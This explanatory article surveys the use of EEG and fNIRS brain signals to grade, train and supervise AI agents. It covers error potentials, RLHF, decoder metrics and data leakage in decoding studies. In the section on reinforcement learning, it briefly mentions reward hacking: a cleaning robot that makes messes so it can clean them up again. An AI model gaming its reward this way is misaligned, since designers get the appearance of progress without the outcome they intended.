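# Using human brain signals to judge the performance of AI agents

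## Brain signals, and how agents learn from people

When people watch a machine make a mistake, they react, and sensors on the head can detect part of that reaction. A small field between neuroscience and machine learning tries to use these recordings to judge AI agents. An agent here is any AI system that chooses actions in an environment, such as a game player, a robot controller, or a language model using tools. These judgements could be used to grade an agent, help train it, or warn that it is going wrong while it works.

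In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment they ran at Tufts University with 25 people, using a simulated robot arm and two video games. In the robot arm task, a volunteer sat two feet from a screen, wearing a headband that shone infrared light into the forehead. The volunteer only had to watch the arm and think about how well it was doing. In one attempt the arm picked up a block and set it down on a marked spot. In a later attempt it jerked and the block fell. Afterwards a program received the headband's recording, cut into stretches of a few seconds, and guessed for each stretch whether the arm was performing well or badly.

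The program makes its guess from a recording of one person's reaction, without any data on the arm itself. People miss things, misunderstand them, and disapprove of moves that turn out well. At best, the recording can reveal a perceived error, which is something the watcher took for a mistake, whether or not it was one.

### Two ways of recording from outside the skull

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, usually 32, 64 or 128 of them (Beres, 2017, *Time is of the Essence*). Each reading is the difference in voltage between two sites. A single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, which is too short to register at the scalp. The voltages that arise where one cell receives signals from another last up to 200 milliseconds, and when a large group of neighbouring cells produces them at the same time, their sum reaches the electrode.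 EEG can therefore follow events in the brain almost as they happen, but it is much worse at locating them because the voltages spread on their way through the head.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) works with light. Skin and bone let some near-infrared light through, and the blood pigment haemoglobin absorbs it differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. A source on the head sends light in, and a detector about three centimetres away collects what scatters back. Pinti, Tachtsidis and colleagues (2018), in *The present and future use of functional near‐infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS)*, explain how the commonest devices get from light to oxygen. For each wavelength, the change in light loss ΔA is

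ΔA = (ε₁Δc₁ + ε₂Δc₂) × d × DPF

where Δc₁ and Δc₂ are the changes in the concentration of haemoglobin with and without oxygen, ε₁ and ε₂ state how strongly each absorbs that wavelength, d is the distance from source to detector, and DPF corrects for the longer, scattered path that the light really takes. One wavelength gives one equation with two unknowns, so the device uses at least two. The Tufts headband is of a more elaborate type, but it also used two, at 690 and 830 nanometres. They lie on either side of the 800-nanometre point where the two forms of haemoglobin swap places as the stronger absorber.

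Oxygen is an indirect measure of brain activity. When a patch of brain becomes active, the body sends it more fresh blood than it needs, and the light detects this surplus. The surplus takes seconds to build up and longer to drain away. The table below compares the two instruments. Its figures come from Pinti and colleagues, and the row on contamination draws on *Multimodal fNIRS–EEG sensor fusion* (Codina, Blankertz and von Lühmann, 2025).

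| | EEG | fNIRS |
|---|---|---|
| What it picks up | Summed voltages of nerve cells | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface |
| Timing of the response | Within milliseconds | Peak after 5–6 seconds, back to baseline at about 16 |
| Readings per second | Over 1,000 | Up to 10 |
| Spatial detail | 5–9 cm | 2–3 cm |
| Tolerance of movement | Limited | Very good |
| Main contamination | Eye movements, head and neck muscles | Scalp blood flow, heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure |

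Although fNIRS takes ten readings a second, the blood responses it measures are slow, so the responses to two mistakes three seconds apart overlap however often the device samples them. fNIRS is more comfortable and convenient than EEG. People can walk and talk while wearing it, whereas many EEG caps need gel under each electrode, and *New Directions in Exercise Prescription*, a review of brain recording during exercise, lists sweat among the things that spoil the signal. But fNIRS researchers have no agreed procedure for analysing their data, and Pinti and colleagues warn that different choices of filter or channel can lead to different results from the same recording.

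### Responses to errors and to words that do not fit

The brain's reaction to a single event is hard to see in raw EEG because it is small and mixed with other brain activity. Researchers therefore repeat the same kind of event many times, cut out the stretch of recording that follows each one, line the stretches up and average them. This cancels out activity unrelated to the event and leaves the event-related potential (ERP), a wave with characteristic peaks. But a person watching an agent sees each mistake only once, so a program that judges a single action has to work from one noisy response instead of the typical one shown in textbooks.

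The most relevant brain wave here is the error-related potential (ErrP), which occurs after a person perceives an error, their own or another's. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, place its negative peak between 80 and 300 milliseconds after the event and its positive peak between 200 and 500. In their example, one person's average over 185 trials, the negative peak comes at about 250 milliseconds and the positive peak at about 350.

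The N400 is a negative brain wave produced during reading. According to *A time and place for language comprehension*, it starts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a word appears and peaks at about 400. Beres gives the classic example of a sentence that produces one: "I take my coffee with cream and *dog*". An ending that is odd but possible, such as string beans planted in a car, produces a smaller N400. A word suddenly printed in capitals does not produce one, and neither does a simple grammatical error like "four leg".

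Researchers have traditionally linked the P600, a positive wave between 500 and 800 milliseconds after a word, to grammar. *Single-trial neurodynamics reveal N400 and P600 coupling in language comprehension* describes later experiments in which a P600 also followed sentences with problems of meaning, such as one in which a hearty meal "was devouring". Theorists still disagree about what the N400 and P600 each reflect.

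These signals mark a poor fit between a word and what the reader expected. They are appealing for rating a language model's output because a reader produces them word by word, with no effort to rate anything. But a false statement in smooth, predictable prose may well trigger no signal, and a true statement may trigger one just because it is surprising.

fNIRS has no such catalogue of named waves. The recordings that matter for judging agents come from the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, where a headband can reach the skin without hair in the way. Blood oxygen there rises and falls over several seconds with mental workload, attention and decision-making. Santaniello and colleagues chose the region partly because earlier research had tied it to decisions about reward, both in people playing a video game and in people watching someone else play. A change in this signal might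 mean that the watcher disapproves of the arm. It might also mean that the scene has become harder to follow. Whether anything in the recording separates the two is for experiment to settle.

### From recording to score

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into input for a machine. Engineers developed most of them so that people with severe paralysis could steer a wheelchair or choose letters on a screen, which takes deliberate effort. In a passive brain-computer interface, the person is not trying to send a command. Brouwer, Zander and colleagues (2015), in *Using neurophysiological signals that reflect cognitive or affective state*, define it by the absence of "conscious or effortful communication". Alimardani and Hiraki (2020), in *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a car that sounds an alarm when the driver's EEG shows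 drowsiness. They also count error detection as passive. An error-related potential (ErrP) needs an outside event to trigger it, but the person who produces it is not trying to tell the machine anything.

The Tufts group took several steps to turn the headband's readings into a judgment of the robot arm. It first recorded 20 seconds of rest before each task as a baseline. It then filtered out fluctuations too fast or too slow to come from the blood response, keeping those between 0.001 and 0.2 cycles per second. This range excludes the heartbeat, which occurs roughly once per second. EEG researchers also filter their signal, which changes much faster.

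Next the program cuts the recording into time windows. The Tufts windows were mostly 5 to 7 seconds long, to allow for the delay in the blood's response, and a new one began every second or two, so neighbouring windows overlapped. EEG windows are far shorter and usually start from a known event. Alimardani and Hiraki point out that outside the laboratory the program often has no such starting point, because there is no record of when the person noticed that something was wrong. Starting from a known event works well for a gripper that closes at a definite instant, but not for an arm that drifts slowly off course.

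For each window, the program then calculates features, a few numbers that summarize the trace. The Tufts group used the mean, the standard deviation, the slope and intercept of a fitted line, and two measures of the shape of the distribution (skewness and kurtosis). A decoder, a model trained on labelled examples, turns the features into a label or a score. One of the simplest decoders, k-nearest neighbours, finds the stored windows whose features are closest to those of the new window and assigns the most common label among them. The output can be a good-or-bad label, a grade on a three-step scale, or a number for how far the agent strayed from good play. Because recordings differ from person to person, developers often calibrate the decoder to each new wearer with labelled recordings from that person.

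Some of the labels may not match the brain signals. The experimenters made the arm fail on purpose by switching its controller, at a random moment, from near-optimal actions to bad ones for the rest of the attempt. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same project, gives the probability of a switch as roughly 0.3. The experimenters labeled each window by the arm's state at the window's last moment, so a window that ends one second after the switch counts as bad, although the blood has hardly begun to respond. Later windows in the same attempt do not have this problem if the attempt lasts long enough.

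A more basic problem is that the labels were based on what the arm did, while the recording measured the watcher's response. If the watcher missed a fault, the window was still labelled bad in the training data, even though it contained no reaction to the fault. Brouwer and colleagues advise researchers to check a supposed mental state against several measures, such as behaviour, the person's own report and knowledge of the task. They caution that when the person's report disagrees with the recording, the report is not necessarily the less reliable of the two. They also observe that non-experts tend to think brain data is more objective than it is, a risk to keep in mind when a decoder gives a score to two decimal places.

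### How an agent learns, and where people come in

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that the training procedure tries to make as large as possible over time. For the robot arm, the state could be the positions of gripper and block, and the actions small movements plus opening and closing the gripper. Let the reward be 1 when the block lands on the mark and 0 at every other step. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the value of a run is

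G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a run that places the block on its third step is worth 0.81 and one that takes six steps is worth 0.59, so training favours the quicker route.

Many algorithms also keep an estimate V of how much reward lies ahead of each state. After every step they correct it by the gap between the estimate and what happened:

gap = R + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose V is 0.5 when the arm is holding the block just above the mark. The arm lets go, the reward is 1, and the run ends, so the value of what follows is 0. The gap is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the algorithm raises its estimate for that state. On later runs, the estimate for the state one step earlier rises too, and so on back to the start.

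An untrained robot arm may make a great many attempts before it earns its first reward of 1. Poole and Lee say such methods need millions of samples, even for games that people find simple. Designers can add rewards for partial progress, but these easily miss part of what the designers intended. For example, a robot rewarded for each thing it cleans can earn a lot of reward by making a mess and cleaning it up again.

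Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lets human judgements supply or shape the reward. In the version that Poole and Lee credit to Christiano and colleagues, a person looks at two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns to give every moment a number, so that the clips people prefer get the higher totals. If two clips total T₁ and T₂, the model puts the probability that a person prefers the first at

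P = exp(T₁) / (exp(T₁) + exp(T₂))

If the reward model gives two options totals of 2 and 1, for instance, the predicted probability that a person will choose the first is 73%. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities agree with the choices people made, and the model then replaces a hand-written rule. OpenAI used this general method to train ChatGPT with human judgements.

All of this is explicit feedback, in which a person deliberately gives a verdict, and it takes a lot of work. Poole and Lee cite about 5,500 comparisons for Atari games, and harder tasks presumably need more. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) adds that button presses and annotations tire people and interrupt their interaction with a robot. Zander et al. (2016) complain more broadly that computer users must always translate what they want into a series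 of small commands.

Implicit feedback comes from reactions that the person did not intend as feedback, such as facial expressions, gestures and brain signals. Poole and Lee reserve the name "intrinsic feedback" for signals from the body. In principle, a decoder's output can be used as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes a design in which a decoder trained beforehand converts EEG into a probability of error, which becomes part of the reward. The person watching does not need to speak or move, an advantage that *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) claims for fNIRS. This could give someone with advanced motor neurone disease a say in how an assistive robot behaves when they would otherwise have none. Implicit feedback would also let people assess their own performance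 while doing a task, which is nearly impossible with a button.

The case for brain signals is weaker on speed, effort and accuracy. People typically press a feedback button 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, so an ErrP saves a fraction of a second at most, and fNIRS is several seconds slower. Poole and Lee consider it unsettled whether brain signals provide faster or more consistent feedback than deliberate ratings. Brain signals also take effort to provide, because the watcher has to pay attention. The Tufts volunteers were even told to reflect on the agent's performance, which is already a mild form of rating. Finally, decoding a brain signal introduces errors, whereas a button press conveys what the person meant, apart from the occasional slip.

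### Grading, training and supervising

How much those errors matter depends on what the score is for. Someone evaluating an agent can record first and analyse later, as Brouwer and colleagues describe for comparisons between interface designs, so speed hardly matters and either instrument will work. The evaluator can also pool data from many watchers and many attempts, so a decoder that is only slightly better than guessing might still rank two robot controllers correctly.

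Training uses the score as a reward, which changes how the agent behaves. Random errors in the score slow learning but, unlike consistent errors, tend to average out over many trials. If watchers reliably react badly to a movement that looks clumsy but is the safest way to carry the block, the agent learns to avoid that movement, and more data from the same watchers reinforces the mistake.

To supervise an agent while it works, the system has to decide from a single reaction to an event, soon enough for someone to stop the agent or undo what it did. There is no time to average over repeated reactions, and every false alarm interrupts useful work. EEG is fast enough in principle to stop a robot arm mid-movement. An fNIRS warning would come after a dropped block had hit the floor, so fNIRS could at most help with slower failures, such as an agent that spends several minutes working towards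 the wrong goal.

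## How to read a decoding score

Each of these uses needs a decoder that is right often enough, and researchers measure how often it is right in several ways. Suppose a robot arm takes 100 actions, 20 of which are errors. A decoder labels every action from a watcher's brain recording, with these results:

| | Decoder raises an alarm | Decoder stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action was an error | 16 | 4 | 20 |
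| Action was fine | 16 | 64 | 80 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, (16 + 64) / 100 = 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. Only 16 of the 32 alarms were real errors, so precision is 50%. Sensitivity (machine-learning papers usually say recall) is the share of errors that the decoder caught, 16 / 20 = 80%. Specificity is the share of fine actions that it left alone, 64 / 80 = 80%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity:

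F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.62

A decoder that never raised an alarm would also reach 80% accuracy here, because 80 of the actions were fine. But its F1 would be 0, and its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would be 50%, compared with 80% for the decoder in the table. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) warns that accuracy alone is not enough, particularly when one class is much more common than the other.

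Most decoders produce a score, and someone picks the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms, so all the figures above depend on the threshold chosen. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one error and one fine action in which the error has the higher score. If two errors score 0.9 and 0.4 and two fine actions score 0.5 and 0.2, the error scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Even a good AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a user would get at a particular threshold.

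### What guessing would score

With classes of equal size, the expected accuracy from guessing is one divided by the number of classes, or 50% for good versus bad, 33% for three grades of performance, and 2.5% for 40 kinds of picture. The F1 expected by chance also depends on how the decoder guesses. On balanced data with two classes, random guessing scores about 0.5, but a decoder that labels everything bad has a sensitivity of 1 and a precision of 0.5 for that class, which gives an F1 of 0.67 without using the recording. Some researchers average the F1 of the two classes, and the same constant answer then scores 0.33. In their study of agent performance, Santaniello and colleagues give chance as 0.50 for two classes and 0.33 for three, which are the values for random guessing, not for the best constant answer.

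Guessers also get lucky. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, trained standard classifiers on pure random noise and saw two-class accuracies of 70% and higher when the samples were small. For n trials and c equally likely classes, the probability that a guesser gets at least z right is

P = Σ (from i = z to n) C(n, i) × (1/c)^i × (1 − 1/c)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. With 20 trials and two classes, a guesser gets 14 or more right about 6% of the time. The table below, from Combrisson and Jerbi's figures, shows the accuracy that a decoder has to beat before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, at the usual 5% level.

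| Trials | Two classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 40% |
| 40 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 100 | 58% | 32% |
| 200 | 56% | 30% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 28.2% |

Whether a borderline score counts as better than guessing depends on the test. By this table, 59 right out of 100 just passes. *Better than random?* (Müller-Putz, Scherer and colleagues, 2008) treats the same score as no better than guessing, because its test also allows for scores unusually far below 50%, which raises the upper limit to 59.6%.

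Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, show how to report decoding accuracy relative to chance. They trained decoders on the EEG of people judging whether a cursor had jumped towards its target. They then compared the two participants' accuracies, 67.4% and 64.1%, with a chance threshold of 56.2%, calculated for their number of trials, instead of with 50%.

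A permutation test can replace the formula. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the decoder and records its score, 99 times in all. If the real score beats all 99, luck alone would produce such a result about one time in a hundred.

Both methods assume that the trials are independent, but overlapping windows are not. A three-minute recording cut into 6-second windows, one starting every second, yields 175 windows. Counting each window as a trial gives a threshold of 56%. But only 30 windows fit in the recording without overlapping, and the threshold for 30 trials is 63%. Even 30 overstates the number of independent trials if the agent made only a few attempts in those three minutes.

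### Test data that the decoder has already seen

A decoder's score is meaningful only if the test data is new to the decoder. Researchers usually train the decoder on part of the recording and test it on the rest. In cross-validation, they split the recording into several parts and test on each part once, training on the others each time. Data leakage occurs when information about the test data gets into training.

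Overlapping windows are the simplest way for test data to leak into training. Neighbouring 6-second windows that start one second apart share 5 of their 6 seconds. If a researcher shuffles all the windows and trains on 60% of them, the chance that both immediate neighbours of a test window stay out of the training data is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The other 84% of test windows have a near-copy in training, nearly always with the same label. A k-nearest-neighbours decoder can usually classify these windows correctly just by matching them to their near-copies. Santaniello and colleagues put 60% of their data into training and do not state whether they kept all the windows from one attempt together.

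*A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification* (Khan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the split can affect accuracy. The researchers recorded fNIRS from 38 people in a driving simulator who were also doing a memory task at three levels of difficulty, and trained a small neural network to tell the levels apart. Accuracy dropped substantially when they replaced a random split with a test on people whose data the network had not seen. The best result on new people was 56%, where chance is 33%. Some of that drop comes from differences between people and would remain without leakage. But overlapping windows did best under the random split and worse than separate ones on new people, as one would expect if the overlap had put near-copies of the test data in the training set.

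The problem remains even without the overlap, because recordings drift. Electrodes dry out and people slump and get drowsy, so signals recorded a minute apart are more alike than signals recorded half an hour apart. If all the examples of one class come from the same few minutes, a decoder can learn to identify that class by when it was recorded.

The best-known dispute about this concerns an experiment by Spampinato and colleagues, in which six people looked at 2,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object. Each block showed all 50 photographs of one kind in a row, for half a second each. A neural network then identified the kind of object from the EEG with 83% accuracy, where chance is 2.5%. Its training and test data came from the same blocks.

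Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, reanalysed the data and found that a single millisecond of recording, taken at a random moment while the picture was showing, was enough for over 90% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a brain response that unfolds over time. When they tested on a person left out of training, accuracy fell to chance. That drop might only reflect differences between brains, so their tests on new recordings from one volunteer are more informative. They showed the pictures in random order, and no decoder beat chance. Then they gave every picture in a block the same arbitrary label, whatever it showed, and accuracy rose to nearly 100% because the decoders were identifying the block.

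The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that slow drift had inflated the 83%, and reported about 50% after filtering it out. They blamed Li's results on sessions of over 23 minutes without a break, compared with about four minutes in their own experiment. Such long sessions, they argued, would bore the volunteer and leave little but drift to decode. They also tried to classify the blank screens between blocks, where drift should have persisted, and got barely above chance.

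*Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports high decoding scores from recordings that contain no brain activity. Xu and colleagues fitted electrode caps to ten watermelons, recorded each for over an hour, and labelled the recordings to match the layouts of three published experiments. In the layout with 40 kinds of picture, a simple network reached 88.8% accuracy. In a two-class layout from research on listening, it reached 82.7%, but this fell to 50.0%, which is chance, when they kept each continuous stretch of recording entirely in training or entirely in test. Using EEG from people listening to speech, they also decoded 40 kinds of picture with 70% accuracy, although those people had never seen the pictures.

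They also found that filtering does not fix the problem, since every frequency band carried enough information about time to support high accuracy. This weakens the 50% accuracy that Palazzo and colleagues defend, because it still comes from training and test data from the same blocks. Some of that accuracy may reflect a real response to the pictures, but that split cannot show how much. Splitting one person's data differently would not help, because each class of object had just one block, and holding out that block would leave no examples of the class to train on.

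Experiments with agents can have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the Tufts study, a failing agent kept failing until the attempt ended, so each failure produced a small block of consecutive bad windows.

Overlap between training and test data inflates scores by very different amounts in different studies. *CoupleFlow* (2026), on decoding which of two speakers a listener is attending to, found that testing on windows from trials already used in training inflated accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points. Letting the same stories recur in training and test, with whole trials held out, added at most 2 points. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026), mixing sessions between training and test raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average, and in one of the six comparisons the decoder did better on the unseen session. Correcting a doubtful score therefore requires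 rerunning the analysis with the training and test data properly separated, because there is no standard amount to subtract.

Researchers should split the data into training and test sets before cutting it into windows. All data from one attempt should go in the same set, so that near-identical windows don't end up in both. If the signal drifts over a whole session, each session has to stay in one set, and if the claim is about new people, all of each person's data does too. The experimenter also has to mix good and bad agent behaviour throughout the session, because no split can correct for drift if all the failures come in the last ten minutes.

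Choosing settings on the test data is a less obvious form of data leakage. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, compared over 100,000 trained networks. When they used the same held-out person's data to decide when to stop training and to score the result, a larger network detected Parkinson's disease with a median accuracy of 100%. When they used different people for the two steps, scores fell and the smallest network scored highest.

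Published results sometimes suggest that a decoder has learned when a signal was recorded instead of what the person was doing. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines recordings in which people wrote all the examples of one letter in the same part of the session. The decoder tends to confuse neighbours in the alphabet, such as f and g, whose shapes have little in common. If the letters came in alphabetical order, the decoder was probably using the time of recording. Researchers can also check their own data by giving arbitrary labels to blocks of the recording. If the decoder learns those labels too, its original score may also depend on timing.

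### The same people or new ones

The meaning of even a clean score depends on whose recordings were used to train and test the decoder. A within-person test uses separate recordings from one person. It shows whether a decoder would work for someone who has already completed calibration, and if the test data comes from the same afternoon as the training data, it shows this only for that afternoon.

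A pooled test trains a decoder on recordings from a group of people and tests it on other recordings from the same group. It shows whether one decoder can serve a fixed team whose members have all supplied labelled data. It is not evidence about people in general, even though the decoder has learned from many brains. To learn whether a new person could use the headband without first supplying labelled data, researchers need a cross-subject test, which keeps some people out of training entirely. Many then calibrate the decoder to the new person and test again to see how much this helps.

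Pooled tests also have their own leak, because people's recordings are recognisable. A decoder can identify the person and exploit anything that person's labels have in common. In the disease datasets that Del Pup and colleagues used, every person has a single label, sick or healthy, so identifying the person is enough to predict the label. When windows from the same people were in both the training and test data, three of the four networks reached accuracies close to 100%. On new people, the best network's median accuracy was 85% for Parkinson's and 58% for distinguishing between Alzheimer's, another dementia and health. The drop was much smaller in a task where everyone moved, or imagined moving, both the left and the right fist. Studies of agents resemble the fist task because each watcher sees good and bad behaviour, so this leak should be modest unless some watchers saw far more failures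 than others. Del Pup and colleagues cite a review of 63 deep-learning studies of EEG, of which only 27% had clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split.

*fNIRSAtlas* (Mäkelä and Ruotsalo, 2026) is the best overall guide to the gap between familiar and new people, because it compares ten decoding methods across 23 fNIRS tasks. The best method averaged 64.9% within a person and 57.8% on new people. The tasks have two, three or four classes, and chance averages about 42% across them, so moving to new people removes roughly a third of the margin over chance. Accuracy also varies widely by task. Within a person, the best decoders distinguished mental arithmetic from rest with up to 98.6% accuracy. On new people, none of the ten methods exceeded 28% in sorting emotional states into four classes, where chance is 25%. Disapproval of a robot arm is arguably closer to an emotion than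 to mental arithmetic.

Testing a decoder on new people from the same laboratory keeps the equipment and procedure the same. A stricter test uses a sample from outside the original study, and decoders can also fail that test. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* reports an EEG classifier that did not exceed chance in external validation samples.

### Rare errors and several watchers

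Researchers usually balance their test data, with about as many bad examples as good ones. A working agent makes far fewer mistakes than that, and precision depends heavily on how rare they are. If a share p of actions are errors,

precision = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The decoder from the start of this section has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so its precision is 80% when half the actions are errors. If only 100 of 10,000 actions are errors, it catches 80 of the errors but also flags 20% of the 9,900 correct actions, which is 1,980 false alarms. Its precision is then 80 / 2,060, or about 4%, so someone who checked every alarm would find nothing wrong about 24 times out of 25. For half of the alarms to be real at this error rate, specificity would have to rise to about 99.2%.

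Using several watchers could help. Suppose five people each wear a sensor, their decoders all have the same 80% figures, and the system sounds an alarm when at least three decoders flag an error. If the decoders err independently, the system catches 94% of errors and wrongly flags 5.8% of fine actions. Over the same 10,000 actions, that makes 94 real alarms and 573 false ones, a precision of about 14%. A stricter rule reduces false alarms but misses more errors. Requiring four of the five to agree raises precision to 53% and catches 74% of errors. If all five must agree, 91% of alarms are real, but the system misses two in three errors.

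All of these figures depend on the watchers' errors being independent, which is true of only some errors. Blinks, slipped headbands and wandering attention differ between watchers, so a vote removes many of the errors they cause. But all five watchers see the same screen from much the same angle and share expectations about how a competent arm moves, which can lead them to make the same errors. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of ρ, averaging k watchers removes only as much noise as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, five watchers are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and no number of watchers is equivalent to more than 3.3.

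The correlation is worst when the action itself misleads people. If an error looks fine to all five watchers, their brains produce no error signal for the decoders to detect. Precision suffers when fine actions look wrong. Suppose 5% of fine actions look wrong to every watcher, perhaps because the arm takes an odd but safe route around an obstacle. Among 9,900 fine actions, that is 495 false alarms, and extra watchers only confirm them. Even if the crowd caught all 100 real errors and raised no other false alarms, precision would be 100 / 595, or 17%.

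## The brain's response to an agent's mistake, measured with EEG

### From one's own errors to a machine's

Psychologists discovered the error-related potential (ErrP) in people who had just made a mistake themselves. In a choice reaction task, a person presses one of two keys as quickly as possible, depending on what appears on a screen, and sometimes presses the wrong one. In the early 1990s, groups led by Michael Falkenstein and William Gehring averaged the EEG around the wrong presses and found a negative wave over the front and middle of the scalp that was much stronger than after correct presses.

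In 2004, van Schie and colleagues reported that activity in the medial frontal cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobes, also changes when people watch somebody else make errors. Researchers began studying responses to machine errors because brain-computer interfaces often misread their users. In 2000, Schalk and colleagues described an error potential in people using an EEG-based communication system, and in 2005 Ferrez and Millán published a method for detecting such interaction errors automatically.

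Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, distinguish between a machine misreading its user and a machine doing its own task while a person silently watches, as someone supervising an agent does. They describe the brain's response as similar in both situations in its general shape, peak timing and frequencies. But a watcher has to see the mistake and know the task well enough to recognise it, whereas people who press the wrong key already know which key they meant to press.

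### The waveform and its source

Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019), in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control*, recorded 15 people steering a robot arm that sometimes stopped without warning. At an electrode on the midline, slightly in front of the crown, the average response dips by 0.7 microvolts at 246 milliseconds after the stop, rises to 8.5 microvolts at 354 milliseconds, and falls to −7.0 microvolts at 568 milliseconds. The textbook wave instead starts with a clear negative peak. The filter used here shifted that peak to after the positive one, because it ran live and could use only past readings.

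The timing of the peaks also depends on which event the researcher chooses as time zero. In Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, a robot arm swept past a wine glass, and people let go of a joystick when they thought the arm would hit the glass. Measured from the release, the negative peak came at about 10 milliseconds, too early to be a reaction to anything seen after letting go. The wave had begun about 100 milliseconds before the release. The release marks the end of a judgement that had already begun, so these times are not comparable with times measured from a visible event.

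Researchers usually place the source of this response in the anterior cingulate cortex, which is part of the medial frontal cortex. Some of the evidence comes from monkey recordings, cited by Xu and colleagues, in which cells there became active when an expected reward did not arrive. In people, researchers have to estimate the source from scalp voltages, using a model of the head.

### The 2016 cursor experiment

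The best-known study of people judging a machine's moves is Zander, Krol and colleagues (2016), *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity*. Nineteen people in Berlin watched a red cursor jump between the nodes of a four-by-four grid with a target in one corner. Each jump went to one of up to eight neighbouring nodes, chosen at random during calibration. A one-second countdown preceded each jump, so participants knew exactly when to expect it. They pressed one key if the jump seemed acceptable and another if it did not. The system logged these presses but didn't use them to steer the cursor. The participants didn't know that their brain activity would influence the cursor, but they were deliberately judging every jump.

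For each jump, the decoder took the average voltage at each of 64 electrodes in each of eight successive 50-millisecond windows, giving 512 numbers. It multiplied each number by a weight and added the results. The researchers trained the weights on 600 jumps per person to distinguish jumps straight towards the target from jumps at least 135° off course, leaving out the jumps in between.

The response grew with the size of the deviation. A peak at about 180 milliseconds changed steadily with the angle between the jump and the direction of the target. The decoder's average output also changed steadily with this angle, even for intermediate angles missing from its training, and a linear fit explained 76% of the variation in these averages. The effect levelled off for large deviations, with no reliable difference in peaks among the three groups of jumps that were 124° or more off course. The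 signal therefore distinguishes good jumps from slightly bad ones better than it distinguishes bad jumps from terrible ones. When the researchers traced the decoder's weights back to likely sources in the brain, most of the useful activity came from the medial prefrontal cortex.

Sixteen of the participants then took part in a live test. Whenever the decoder labelled a jump as correct, the cursor became more likely to jump that way again. The table gives the median number of jumps it took to reach the target.

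| Grid | Random cursor | Steered by the decoder | Steered with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 27 | 13 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 90 | 23 | 14 |

On the small grid, the median number of jumps to reach the target was 17 lower for perfect movement than for random movement, and the decoder achieved 14 of those 17, or 82% of the possible improvement. On the large grid, which the decoder had not been trained on, it achieved 88%. Some runs were long, which the medians don't show. Sixteen people each watched 120 jumps on the small grid, and the cursor reached the target 88 times in total, or about once every 22 jumps.

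The cursor combined many classifications, so a small number of jumps does not imply high accuracy on each jump. If a decoder is right about single jumps 70% of the time, the majority of five independent classifications of the same direction is right 84% of the time. When Mihić Zidar and colleagues later repeated this task with two people, single-jump accuracies were in the mid-60s, although that decoder had to make a harder distinction, between jumps less than 45° off course and jumps more than 90° off.

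### Surprise or wrongness

An error is usually also a surprise, and the brain responds to surprises whether or not anything has gone wrong. Poole and Lee describe the P300, a positive wave about 300 milliseconds after an event, which is larger for rarer events. The positive part of the ErrP occurs at about the same time, and Batzianoulis and colleagues discuss the suggestion that it is a delayed P300. Most experiments can't separate the response to an error from the response to a rare event, because errors are the rarer event in them. For example, the error in Lopes-Dias and colleagues' experiment was the arm stopping, which happened in only 30% of trials.

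Two cases would show whether the brain's response signals surprise or error. In the first, a robot arm that always takes the short way round a glass suddenly takes a wider, safer route, and the watcher sees at once that this is better. The response should appear if it signals surprise, but not if it signals error. In the second, a badly trained arm that drops nearly every block drops another one. The watcher expects this, so the response should appear only if it signals error.

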